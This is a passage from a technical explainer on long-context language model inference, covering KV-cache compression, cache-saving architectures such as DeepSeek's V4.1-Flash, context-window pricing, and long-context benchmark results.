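| KIVI, 2 bits | 5.2 GB | 1.25 times | 4.82 times | perplexity rises by 0.03 to 0.3 |
| H2O, half the tokens | 21.0 GB | 1.13 times | 1.83 times | keeps 97 to 99% of task scores |
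| SnapKV, a quarter of the tokens | 10.5 GB | 1.21 times | 3.12 times | keeps 96 to 98% of LongBench scores |
| Prefix caching, 8 requests | 14.4 GB on average | 1 | 1 | unchanged |
| CacheGen, storage outside the GPU | 41.9 GB | 1 | 1 | negligible loss |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. For one request, even compressing the cache eightfold speeds up generation by only 25%, because reading the weights takes most of the time. A local user would compress the cache mainly to make a prompt fit in memory. Actual speeds are likely to be lower than those in the table, because the GPU has to unpack the compressed numbers before using them. Singh cites a measurement in which unpacking added 20 to 90% to the running time when the software was not designed for it.

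Eviction fits poorly with prefix caching. A method that uses the test question to decide what to keep would have to compress the examples again for each item. To share one compressed cache among 500 items, the software has to choose before it knows any of the questions. Wesch, Liu and Niehues (2026), in *KV²*, tested methods that work this way. In some of their tests the compressed text included few-shot examples. These are the scores of Llama-3.1-8B with the full cache and with 2% of it:

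| Task | Full cache | KeyDiff, 2% | KVzip, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (question labels, with examples) | 73.0 | 17.0 | 5.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions, with examples) | 91.6 | 91.3 | 87.5 |
| SAMSum (chat summaries, with examples) | 43.8 | 36.6 | 32.3 |
| QMSum (queries on meetings, no examples) | 25.3 | 18.4 | 17.4 |

Performance drops most on TREC, presumably because the model needs the examples to learn which labels are allowed. It probably already knows many of the TriviaQA answers. Keeping only 2% is extreme, and the differences between methods shrink at 10%. Wesch and colleagues' method, which uses a small set of informative tokens to decide what to keep, had the best average at every budget from 2 to 10%. Their software only hid the dropped tokens from the model, so the tests didn't free any memory.

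Average scores can also hide serious errors. Yao and colleagues used KVzip to compress a coding model's cache fourfold. The word-overlap score stayed above 75% of its original value, but the share of answers in a valid code format fell almost to zero. On tasks that required calling software functions with exact arguments, accuracy fell below 10% of its original value.

Compressing the cache is more likely to harm long answers than short ones, because small errors add up. In one of Yao and colleagues' tests, the compressed cache lowered the probability of each token in the original answer by only about 2%. Over 250 tokens, this made the complete answer about 400 times less likely. A different answer can still be good, especially in a summary, where wording is flexible. A one-word label is only a token or so long, so errors have little chance to add up.

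VeriCache avoids the loss from compression by using the compressed cache only to draft tokens. It keeps the full cache in main memory and periodically loads it to check a batch of drafted tokens. The model usually accepts 25 to 40 tokens per check. The output is the same as with the full cache, apart from randomness caused by the hardware, and throughput is up to four times as high. The user still needs enough main memory for the full cache.

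### Measured costs on a desktop machine and on servers

Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia measured how much long contexts slow down current open models. Their local machine was a DGX Spark, a desktop computer whose processor and GPU share 128 GB of memory, of which about 109 GB was available for models. They ran five models with 27 to 230 billion weights, stored at 3 or 4 bits per weight, and served one request at a time. At each context length, they timed the next 1,024 tokens.

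For several of the models, generating a token took about twice as long at the longest contexts as at the shortest, and memory use also grew. This slowdown is modest for such a large increase in length. It is consistent with the earlier calculation for single requests, in which the weights make up much of the data the processor reads. The timings exclude the prefill.

On busy servers, the slowdown was much larger. Belcak and colleagues ran Qwen 3 Coder Next on eight H100s, and GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6 on sixteen. They drew request lengths at random up to a maximum and increased the number of simultaneous requests until throughput peaked. With a maximum of 256K tokens instead of 16K, the servers generated fewer tokens per second by these factors:

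| Model | Reduction in throughput |
|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 3.6 times |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5.6 times |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 7 times |

The cost per generated token rises by the same factors, since the hardware costs the same per hour. It could rise further if each user had a different document, because the caches would take more memory and fewer requests would fit. In the test, all requests were beginnings of the same text, which the server had already processed and could share between them. Few-shot prompts with fixed examples fall between these two cases, because they share the examples but not the test documents.

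### A clinical study on one graphics card

In *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026) show how such limits still affect research on ordinary hardware. They tested four models, with 3 to 9 billion weights each, on 1,000 questions about simulated patient histories. They ran everything in Ollama on a workstation with an RTX 5080, a consumer card with 16 GB of memory. The histories averaged about 35,000 tokens, and the longest had 74,000.

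Akinrele and colleagues compared giving a model the full history with several ways of selecting up to 7,000 tokens from it. Two of the four models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, had 32,000-token windows, so the full history had to be truncated in more than half the cases. Mistral-7B returned a valid answer to only 179 of the 1,000 questions when given the full history. Akinrele and colleagues count the rest as generation failures but don't explain what caused them. They also don't give GPU memory as the reason for the 7,000-token budget.

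These failures to run long prompts properly explain part of the prompts' apparent weakness. On questions that the history could answer, models averaged 44.8% correct with the full text and 63.1% with the best selection method, which combined passages with extracted facts. Without Mistral-7B, the averages are 57.4% and 61.8%, so the advantage of selection shrinks from 18 points to about 4.

The study did not put solved examples in the prompt. Five average histories plus the test history would total about 210,000 tokens, which exceeds the context windows of all four models, including the two that accept 128,000.

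## How do recent long-context models shrink the cache?

Inference libraries manage the cache of a finished model. Developers can also design a model that stores less for each token, but they then have to train it with that design. The cache formula from earlier, $2\times L\times h_{kv}\times d\times b\times n$ bytes, has several factors they can reduce:

| Design | What it reduces | Example |
|---|---|---|
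| Multi-query and grouped-query attention | key-value heads, $h_{kv}$ | Llama-3-70B |
| Latent attention | numbers stored per layer, $2h_{kv}d$ | DeepSeek-V2 |
| Sliding windows | tokens stored in some layers, $n$ | Gemma 4 31B, Step 3.7 Flash |
| Fixed-size states | layers with a growing cache, $L$ | Qwen 3.6 27B, Qwen 3 Coder Next |
| Merging neighbouring tokens | entries per token, $n$ | DeepSeek-V4 |
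| Sharing a cache between layers | separate caches, $L$ | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
| 4-bit storage | bytes per number, $b$ | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |

In all of these models, the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, but more slowly.

### Fewer heads and compressed latents

In the 2017 transformer, every query head had its own keys and values. Multi-query attention gives all the query heads in a layer a single shared set. Grouped-query attention falls between the two, with one set for each group of heads. Llama-3-70B has 8 groups per layer, and its cache for the meeting prompt takes 28 GB. A single set per layer would reduce that to 3.5 GB. Heads that share a set still have different queries, but they match them against the same keys, so wider sharing makes the model less flexible.

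Sharing keys and values among attention heads can affect the size of the cache more than the size of the model does. In Singh's comparison, Llama-2-13B, which doesn't share them, stores 0.82 MB per token. That is 2.5 times as much as Llama-3-70B, which does share them and has five times as many weights.

Multi-head latent attention compresses the keys and values instead. For each token, a layer stores one short vector, called a latent, from which learned matrices can produce the keys and values of all the heads. In DeepSeek-V2, the latent has 512 numbers, and another 64 carry information about the token's position. With 60 layers and 2 bytes per number, the cache takes

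$$60\times(512+64)\times 2=69{,}120\ \text{bytes per token}$$

or 6 GB for the meeting prompt. Llama-3-70B stores 2,048 numbers per layer where DeepSeek-V2 stores 576. The extra matrices add arithmetic, but during decode the processor usually has arithmetic capacity to spare.

### Sliding windows and fixed-size states

In a sliding-window layer, each token attends only to the most recent tokens, so the software can discard older keys and values. Belcak and colleagues describe two current models with such layers. Gemma 4 31B alternates layers that have a window of 1,024 tokens with layers that attend to the whole text. In Step 3.7 Flash, three of every four layers have a window of 512 tokens.

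If $L_w$ of the $L$ layers have a window of $w$ tokens, the cache for a longer prompt takes

$$2h_{kv}\,d\,b\,\big[(L-L_w)\,n+L_w\,w\big]\ \text{bytes}$$

If Llama-3-70B had the same pattern as Step 3.7 Flash, its 20 full layers would need 7.1 GB for the meeting prompt, and its 60 window layers only 0.13 GB. The total would be about a quarter of the original 28 GB. Smaller windows would hardly reduce it further, because the full layers account for nearly all of it.

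Information can travel further than one window because each layer can carry it up to one window further. Sixty layers with windows of 512 tokens could in principle reach back about 31,000 tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on the model of that name, cites earlier work showing that the actual reach of window layers is much shorter than this theoretical limit. In the meeting prompt, the first example starts more than 80,000 tokens before the answer, so the model can use it only through the full layers.

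Other layers replace the list of keys and values with a matrix of fixed size. In Qwen 3.6 27B and Qwen 3 Coder Next, three of every four layers are of this kind, using a method called Gated DeltaNet, and the fourth has full attention. The basic idea is easiest to see in a simpler version. For each token, the layer adds the product of its value and key to a matrix $S$, and it reads from the matrix by multiplying it by a query:

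$$S_t=S_{t-1}+v_t k_t^{\top},\qquad o_t=S_t q_t$$

If a query matches one stored key and is at right angles to the others, the result is exactly that key's value. But at most 128 keys can all be at right angles to each other if they have 128 dimensions, so the stored values start to mix when there are more tokens than that. Gated DeltaNet limits the mixing by removing the old value under a key before writing a new one, and by letting older content fade.

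A 128 × 128 matrix takes as much memory as the keys and values of 64 tokens in one head, and it stays the same size however long the prompt is. It can't hold every detail of a long text, which is presumably why the Qwen models keep full attention in a quarter of their layers.

Those remaining layers can still slow a model down. In Belcak and colleagues' server tests, Qwen 3 Coder Next lost the most throughput at long contexts. It has 80 billion weights but uses only 3 billion for each token, so the cache probably accounts for a large share of its resource use at long lengths, despite the hybrid design.

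### Merging and selecting in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek's V3.2 model (2025) combines latent attention with sparse attention. Sparse attention saves computation and memory reads but doesn't shrink the cache. To reduce storage as well, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) introduces layers that merge neighbouring cache entries.

One kind of layer uses Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA), which works as follows:

1. For each token, compute an entry of 512 numbers that serves as both key and value, along with weights for merging.
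2. Merge every four tokens into one entry by taking a weighted average. The average also includes the four tokens before them, so that neighbouring groups overlap.
3. Score each merged entry for relevance to the current token.
4. Select the entries with the highest scores, 1,024 in V4-Pro or 512 in V4-Flash, and compute ordinary attention over them.

A small component called the indexer does the scoring. It has its own short keys of 128 numbers, one for each merged entry. The score of entry $s$ for token $t$ is

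$$I_{t,s}=\sum_h w_{t,h}\,\max(0,\ q_{t,h}\cdot k_s)$$

where $q_{t,h}$ are the indexer's queries and $w_{t,h}$ are weights that the model computes from the current token. The indexer still has to score every merged entry, but it does so in 4-bit arithmetic, which is much cheaper than full attention.

V4-Pro selects fewer than 5% of the meeting prompt's approximately 21,600 merged entries. The selected entries represent about 4,100 tokens, less than a third of one transcript. The model makes a separate selection for each new token in each CSA layer, so a whole summary can draw on far more of the text.

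The other kind of layer uses Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA), which merges every 128 tokens, or about 96 words, into one entry and attends to all the entries. The meeting prompt compresses to only about 676 entries. V4 alternates the two kinds of layer, presumably so that HCA gives a rough overview of the prompt and CSA supplies the details.

Both kinds also attend to the last 128 tokens without merging them. Recent tokens tend to be the most relevant, and a token can't use the merged entry for its own group because that entry would contain information from later tokens.

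DeepSeek estimates that, at a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 10% of V3.2's cache and 27% of its computation per generated token, although it uses more weights for each token. It puts the smaller V4-Flash at 7% of V3.2's cache and 10% of its computation. The V4 cache is about 2% of the size it would be in a common design with 8 key-value heads of length 128 in 16-bit precision, as in Llama-3-70B. For V4-Pro, which has 61 layers, that is about 5,000 bytes per token. Part of this saving comes from storing most of each entry in 8-bit precision.

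Such a cache has a more complicated layout than usual. For every 128 tokens, a CSA layer stores 32 entries and an HCA layer stores one, while recent tokens that haven't been merged need separate storage. Ordinary paging assumes that all layers store the same amount, so DeepSeek had to design its own cache layout and attention software. An inference library needs similar changes before its users benefit from the smaller cache.

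### The 890 bytes of V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September 2026. The model has 40 layers but only four caches of the whole prompt, because most layers reuse the cache of an earlier one:

| Layers | Caches | Tokens per entry | Entries per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | none, only a local window | – | 0 |
| 3–20 | three, each shared by six layers | 2 | 1.5 |
| 21–40 | one, shared by all twenty | 1 | 1 |

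V4.1-Flash merges fewer tokens than V4. The second half of V4.1-Flash keeps a separate cache entry for every token and saves memory through sharing instead.

An entry has 512 numbers, which take 256 bytes at 4 bits each. Every 16 numbers share a one-byte scale, which adds 32 bytes. The indexer's key has 128 numbers and takes another 64 bytes, plus 4 bytes for scales if there is one for every 32 numbers, as is standard for its format. The total is then

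$$2.5\times(256+32+64+4)=890\ \text{bytes per token}$$

This matches DeepSeek's published figure. With the running examples, the progression looks like this:

| Model | Cache per token | Meeting prompt | Book prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 327,680 bytes | 28 GB | 129 GB |
| DeepSeek-V1 | about 389,000 bytes | 34 GB | 153 GB |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69,120 bytes | 6 GB | 27 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 50,000 bytes | 4.3 GB | 20 GB |
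| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 5,000 bytes | 430 MB | 2 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3,600 bytes | 310 MB | 1.4 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 bytes | 77 MB | 351 MB |

The approximate figures are based on the ratios that DeepSeek reports. The book prompt is too long for any of the models before DeepSeek-V4. V4.1-Flash needs about 1/370 as much cache as Llama-3-70B, so its cache for all six books is smaller than Llama-3-70B's cache for a tenth of one transcript.

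Each layer that shares a cache has its own queries and its own window of 128 recent tokens, and some layers also make a new selection from the shared entries. The first layer in the second half of the model scores the whole prompt and marks up to 16,384 positions as candidates. Later layers that make a new selection choose 512 entries from these candidates, and the remaining layers reuse the latest selection. For the meeting prompt, the candidates cover about a fifth of the text, slightly more than one transcript. They can come from anywhere in the prompt, and they change with every generated token.

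DeepSeek rounds the cached numbers to 4 bits during the later part of training, so the model can adapt to the loss of precision. Ollama's cache settings, by contrast, are applied by users after training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports only a marginal drop in performance from the 4-bit format. The entries for the 128 most recent tokens stay in 8 bits because they are more sensitive to rounding.

### Faster prefill and reuse of examples

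V4.1-Flash also reduces the computation needed to process a prompt. The second half of the model takes its shared cache from the output of layer 20, so most prompt tokens can skip layers 21 to 40. The model uses 8 billion weights for each prompt token and 16 billion for each generated token.

By the formula from earlier, the computation with the weights for the meeting prompt is about $1.4\times10^{15}$ operations, compared with $12.1\times10^{15}$ in Llama-3-70B. A rough count from the published dimensions gives these figures for attention, including the indexers:

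| Prompt | Llama-3-70B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | $9.8\times10^{15}$ | $0.2\times10^{15}$ |
| Books | $203.5\times10^{15}$ | $1.6\times10^{15}$ |

The indexers' computation still grows with the square of the prompt's length, but it is much smaller to begin with. Generation slows down even less, as the computation per generated token rises by only a quarter between 4,000 and one million tokens of context, with lower-precision operations weighted less.

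A small cache also makes it easier to store examples for reuse. The cache for the five example transcripts takes up about 64 MB, which loads in about 0.02 seconds from a disk that reads 3 GB per second. For Llama-3-70B, the cache for the same examples takes up 24 GB and loads in 8 seconds. DeepSeek's service keeps the shared cache for at least 72 hours.

The service keeps the local window entries for only a few minutes. If they are missing, it recomputes them from the last 128 tokens of the stored text, although an exact result would require many more. The model's output can therefore depend slightly on where the stored part of the prompt ended. DeepSeek finds almost no effect on quality, but evaluators comparing runs with and without stored examples may see small differences.

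### Local state and weights

The 890 bytes cover only the part of the cache that grows with the prompt. The local windows add about 3 MB in total, regardless of prompt length, and prefill needs some temporary memory, but both are small compared with the model's weights.

V4.1-Flash has 552 billion weights in its main network, which DeepSeek calls the backbone. It is a mixture-of-experts model: most of its weights belong to separate sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. In each layer, a token uses 6 of 384 selectable experts, plus one that all tokens share. The next token may use different experts, so all of them have to stay available.

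Even at 4 bits per weight, V4.1-Flash's backbone would take 276 GB, which is more than a B200 can hold and about two and a half times the memory available to models on the desktop machine that Belcak and colleagues used. Another 196 billion weights form a lookup table for short sequences of tokens, which can be kept in main memory, where it takes 196 GB. V4.1-Flash therefore needs far more memory for the meeting prompt than Llama-3-70B, even though its cache takes only 77 MB. Llama-3-70B needs 28 GB for its cache and 140 GB for its weights.

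Smaller caches mostly benefit companies that serve many users at once. If 80 GB of memory is left after loading the weights, it could hold the caches of about 1,000 meeting prompts with V4.1-Flash, but only two with Llama-3-70B. For a single graphics card, a smaller hybrid such as Qwen 3.6 27B is more realistic. Its weights take about 14 GB at 4 bits each, and its 256K-token window fits the meeting prompt but not the book prompt.

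### How training extends the window

Like FlashAttention, a smaller cache doesn't extend a model's context window, which depends on the positions the model saw in training. Most current models represent position by rotation. They divide each query and key into pairs of numbers, treat each pair as a point on a plane, and rotate it by an angle proportional to the token's position. If $R_m$ is the rotation for position $m$, then

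$$(R_m q)\cdot(R_n k)=q\cdot(R_{n-m}k)$$

so the match between a query and a key depends on the distance between them and not on their absolute positions. Some pairs turn quickly and distinguish neighbouring tokens, while others turn slowly and register long distances.

Suppose a slow pair turns by 0.0001 radians per token. During training on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, this pair turns by at most 0.82 radians. Across the meeting prompt it turns by 8.65 radians, more than a full circle, so it reaches angles that never occurred in training.

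Rotary position scaling reduces the angles. Dividing all positions by 10.6 brings the slow pair back to 0.82 radians. But it also reduces a fast pair's turn between neighbouring tokens from 1 radian to about 0.09, which makes the order of nearby words harder to detect. Many methods therefore slow down the slow pairs much more than the fast ones. Developers usually then train the model further on long texts so that it can adapt.

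Training on long texts also teaches the model to use information from far back. DeepSeek trained V4 on sequences of 4K tokens, then 16K, 64K and one million. It used dense attention at first and introduced sparse attention at 64K. V4.1-Flash started with sparse attention at 64K and moved to one million after 34 trillion of its 45 trillion training tokens, so it spent about a quarter of its pretraining on sequences of that length. Such training also needs enough long documents, and for V4 DeepSeek emphasized scientific papers and technical reports.

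### Current windows and prices

The largest commercial models now accept about a million tokens. That is enough for 68 example transcripts or 14 example books of average length, plus the test document.

Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a million-token window for all four of its latest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for input. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, whose limits and prices may differ. AI Toolbox, an independent site, lists 1,048,576 tokens for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The table shows windows and input prices published in October and November 2026, along with the Gemini price due to apply from 1 December. The last two columns show the cost of reading the five-example prompts once, excluding output.

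| Model | Window in tokens | Price per million input tokens | Surcharge for long prompts | Meeting prompt | Book prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 million | $8 | none listed | $0.69 | $3.15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 million | $4 | none listed | $0.35 | $1.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 million | $2 | none listed | $0.17 | $0.79 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 million | from $0.10 | none listed | from $0.01 | from $0.04 |
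| GPT-6 Astra | 1.05 million | $10 | double above 272,000 tokens | $0.87 | $7.88 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.05 million | $4 | none listed | $0.35 | $1.58 |

Once a prompt exceeds the limit, OpenAI's surcharge applies to the whole request and also raises the output price by 50%. A prompt with three example books and the test book has about 263,000 tokens and costs $2.63. Adding a fourth example takes the prompt over the limit and raises the cost to $6.57.

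Google had a similar rule for an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which in August 2026 cost $2 per million input tokens up to 200,000 tokens and $4 above that. According to Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon, another model in the current series, has a single rate for all lengths. Anthropic's price list also gives a single rate for the slightly older Claude Mythos 5.1. Long prompts can still cost the provider more per token, and Belcak and colleagues point out that flat pricing hides this higher cost from users.

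Caching the examples makes them much cheaper to reuse. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $0.20 per million tokens for reading stored text, a fortieth of the normal input price. Once the five example transcripts are in the cache, the input for each new meeting costs about $0.13, compared with $0.12 without any examples. For each new book, it costs about $0.59 with examples and $0.53 without. Storing the examples costs extra the first time. On its price list for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to keep text for five minutes and twice the normal price to keep it for an hour.

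The context windows of open models vary more. The figures for the DeepSeek models come from DeepSeek's own reports, and the figure for Gemma 4 26B comes from Google Cloud's *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT*. Belcak and colleagues list the other figures.

| Window | Open models |
|---|---|
| About 1 million tokens | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM 5.2 |
| About 256,000 tokens | Kimi K2.6, Qwen 3 Coder Next, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 4 26B, Step 3.7 Flash |
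| 200,000 tokens | MiniMax M2.7 |

All of these models accept the meeting prompt, but only those in the first row accept the book prompt. The smallest of them, V4-Flash, has 284 billion weights, which take 142 GB at 4 bits each.

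## How well do models use the long prompts they accept?

A model can accept a long prompt and still make poor use of it. With enough memory and a large enough context window, the software can compute attention over all the tokens, but the quality of the answer also depends on which tokens receive the most attention. If much of the attention goes to an example transcript, the model may write a fluent summary that includes decisions from the wrong meeting.

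The effective context length is the longest input on which a model still performs well, and it is often shorter than the context window. To measure it, an evaluator picks a task and a minimum score $\tau$, and looks for the greatest length up to which the score $s$ never falls below $\tau$:

$$L_{\text{eff}}=\max\{L:\ s(\ell)\ge\tau\ \text{for all}\ \ell\le L\}$$

A model's effective length depends on the test and the minimum score chosen. In a test of finding the right item among eight similar ones, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored above 0.82 at lengths of up to 256,000 tokens and 0.59 at one million. Its effective length is therefore at least 256,000 tokens but less than a million if the minimum score is 0.8, and probably the whole window if the minimum is 0.5.

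A model's advertised context window can be a poor guide to how much input it can use effectively. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) cites a 2024 finding from the RULER benchmark that most models' effective length rarely exceeded half the claimed length. On *LongBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark in English and Chinese, MiniMax-Text-01 scored only 45.00 overall, lower than most models with windows of 128,000 tokens, even though it supports up to 4 million.

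### The main kinds of test

| Test | Sample item | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Needle in a haystack | A long text contains the sentence "The secret code of the river is 4821." What is the secret code of the river? | find one planted fact |
| MRCR | A long conversation contains eight poems about tapirs. Repeat the third one. | tell near-identical items apart |
| RULER | Lines scattered through a text set A to 512, B to A, and C to B. Which variables equal 512? | follow a chain, or count |
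| NoLiMa | A text mentions that Mara lives beside the Colosseum. Which character has been to Rome? | match without shared words |
| LongBench v2 | Here is a detective novel. Which of these four characters is the killer? | reason over a real document |
| AA-LCR | Here are several company reports. Whose profit margin fell the most? | combine several real documents |

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, uses the river sentence. The other items are simplified illustrations.

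Needle tests, which ask a model to find a sentence planted in a long text, are the easiest of these long-context tests because the question repeats words from the planted sentence and the surrounding text is usually about something else. Passing one shows that the model can retrieve a fact from far back in the prompt, but not that it can follow an argument. NoLiMa avoids the repeated words, so the model also needs background knowledge to connect the question to the planted sentence, such as the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome. RULER's items are generated by software, so evaluators can make them any length and check the answers automatically, but items such as lists of variables rarely resemble real documents.

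OpenAI's MRCR is closer to a few-shot prompt. The conversation contains several poems written in response to the same request, so a model asked for the third one can identify it only by its place in the conversation. The score measures how closely the output matches the requested text, so a score of 0.59 doesn't mean that 59% of the answers were right.

For LongBench v2, Bai and colleagues asked 97 annotators to write questions about documents they had read. The researchers rejected a question if three language models of the time all answered it correctly, or if a human expert solved it within three minutes. This makes the benchmark hard, but its scores don't measure how well models answer ordinary questions about long documents. The questions also differ between shorter and longer documents, so a lower score on longer ones may have little to do with length.

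AA-LCR, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses document sets of about 100,000 tokens each, so it measures reasoning at roughly one length and can't show where performance starts to fall. LOFT, from Google DeepMind, puts whole document collections into the prompt to test whether a model can replace a search engine or database. Some of its tasks consist of many short examples.

### Early weaknesses

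The best-known early result, from *Lost in the Middle* (2023), is that models found information more reliably near the beginning or end of a prompt than in the middle. Plotting accuracy against the information's position gave a U-shaped curve.

This effect seems to depend on the task. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) points out that the original experiments used narrative passages, several of which could be partly relevant to a question. In its own tests, each question identified an entry by drug, target and assay (a laboratory test) and had only one correct answer. Accuracy did not dip for entries in the middle, even when the prompt filled 97.5% of Claude's context window. Liu placed the river sentence at random depths in neutral text of up to 32,000 tokens, and a model with only 1.5 billion weights found it at least 96% of the time, so its position could have made little difference.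 Neither experiment rules out a position effect in summaries or comparisons, where the model needs many passages at once.

By late 2024, Bai and colleagues described leading models as having perfect recall on the original needle test. Harder tests still exposed weaknesses. According to Liu's summary of NoLiMa, performance declined faster with length when the question and the evidence shared no words. A later study of 18 leading models called the general decline with length "context rot".

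On LongBench v2, the best model that answered directly scored 50.1%, compared with 25% for guessing. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasoned before answering, scored 57.7%. Human experts scored 53.7%, but they could use a search function and give up after 15 minutes, while the median text would take several hours to read. The comparison therefore shows that o1-preview did better than experts working in a hurry.

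### Scores at up to a million tokens

Scores on inputs at or near a million tokens have been published for several models released by June 2026. Newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, may do better.

DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* that retrieval on MRCR is highly stable up to 128,000 tokens and declines visibly beyond that. The scores for eight similar items, used above to illustrate effective length, come from a Hugging Face article also called *DeepSeek-V4*.

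DeepSeek also ran MRCR and CorpusQA, a test that it considers closer to real use, on two competing models. The table gives its scores for the million-token versions of both tests:

| Model | Reasoning effort | MRCR | CorpusQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | maximum | 92.9 | 71.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 76.3 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | none | 44.7 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | high | 83.3 | 56.5 |
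| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | maximum | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | none | 37.5 | 15.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | high | 76.9 | 59.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | maximum | 78.7 | 60.5 |

V4-Pro's MRCR score of 83.5 doesn't match its 0.59 at one million tokens, most likely because 83.5 is an average over lengths of up to a million. CodingFleet, a vendor's blog, reports that Opus 4.6 scored 76% at one million tokens on a second version of MRCR, which is also well below the 92.9 that DeepSeek reports for the same model. Scores labelled "1M" are therefore not always comparable.

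Reasoning before answering nearly doubles V4-Pro's score on MRCR and almost quadruples V4-Flash's on CorpusQA. Presumably the model can use its written reasoning to list the candidates and look each one up, while without it the model has to start its answer with the right one. Raising the reasoning effort to the maximum setting adds only 0.2 points to V4-Pro's score on MRCR but 5.5 on CorpusQA.

Finding one fact is still easier than finding several. CodingFleet has collected these results at one million tokens for a newer needle test called NIAH-2:

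| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One needle | 96% | 89% | 99% | 78% |
| Eight needles | 74% | 56% | 89% | 41% |

These figures are second-hand, but the gap is the same way round for all four models.

Newer models don't always use long prompts better. CodingFleet reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 32.2% on the second version of MRCR at one million tokens, less than half of Opus 4.6's 76%. All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* also notes that the model got worse at retrieving several items from long contexts, although it improved at software engineering and following instructions.

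GraphWalks tests something closer to reasoning. The prompt lists the connections of a large network, and the model has to name every node it can reach from a starting point in a given number of steps (the search task), or every node that points directly to a given one (the parents task). The F1 score works as it does for words, but counts nodes. Agentpedia, which summarises Anthropic's system card (the report that accompanies a new model), gives these scores from June 2026:

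| Model | Search, 256,000 tokens | Search, 1 million | Parents, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 97.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 83.3 |

Scores on this test have risen quickly. A month earlier, LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k*, a leaderboard for search tasks longer than 128,000 tokens, listed Claude Mythos Preview at 80.0%, Opus 4.6 at 61.5% and GPT-5.5 at 45.4%. But both models in the table still scored 12 to 18 points lower at a million tokens than at 256,000.

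Anthropic has since changed how it reports long-context ability. Its system cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Fable 5.1 (September 2026) list only one long-context test, ProgramBench, in which the model must rebuild a program's source code from the compiled program and its documentation. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests and Opus 5 passed 85.4%. Anthropic considers ProgramBench a strong measure of long-context coding because the work can fill the whole million-token window. But much of that context is the model's own commands and their results, and the overall score doesn't separate long runs from short ones, so it is weak evidence of how well a model would read six books.

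The early weaknesses have shrunk unevenly. The best models now find a single, clearly worded fact almost anywhere in a million tokens, and on at least some lookup tasks accuracy no longer dips for facts in the middle of the input. On tasks that require telling similar items apart or following many connections, models still lose accuracy as the input grows from about 256,000 to a million tokens. Even the best system on CorpusQA gets more than a quarter of the answers wrong.

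### Attention and competing passages

One proposed cause is that attention has to cover more tokens. Softmax weights add up to 1, so every additional token takes some weight from the others. If the passage with the answer has a score $s^*$ and the other tokens have scores $s_j$, its share of the attention is

$$a^*=\frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*}+\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose the answer is one token and all the other tokens have the same lower score. The share then depends on how far ahead the answer is:

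| Prompt | Answer ahead by 10 | Answer ahead by 14 |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript, 14,400 tokens | 60% | 99% |
| Meeting prompt, 86,500 tokens | 20% | 93% |
| Book prompt, 394,000 tokens | 5% | 75% |

With a lead of 10, length alone takes most of the attention away from the answer, but with a lead of 14 it does little harm. A few other tokens that match the question closely can do much more harm. If each of the five example transcripts contains one token that matches the question as well as the answer does, the answer's share of attention in the meeting prompt drops from 93% to 16%.

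We can't tell from the formula alone whether length or competition is the main problem, because that depends on the scores in real models. Some theoretical work suggests that length should matter only slightly. In a model that Liu cites, the lead has to grow with $\sqrt{\log N}$ to stay ahead of the strongest of $N$ distractors. By that rule, the book prompt needs a lead only 16% larger than a single transcript does.

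Liu measured the effect in five small open models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights. Each prompt contained the river sentence and ended with a question about the code. Liu kept the length and the position of the sentence fixed and changed only the text around it. The neutral text consisted of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. The competing text consisted of sentences in the same form, such as codes for other things. In a third condition, Liu hid the neutral text from attention but left the position numbers unchanged. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

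| Text around the fact | Accuracy | Typical drop in the correct answer's probability at 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, visible | 96–99% at 32,000 tokens | almost none |
| Neutral, hidden | 48–54% at 32,000 tokens | 3.3-fold |
| Competing | 11–21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens | 117-fold |

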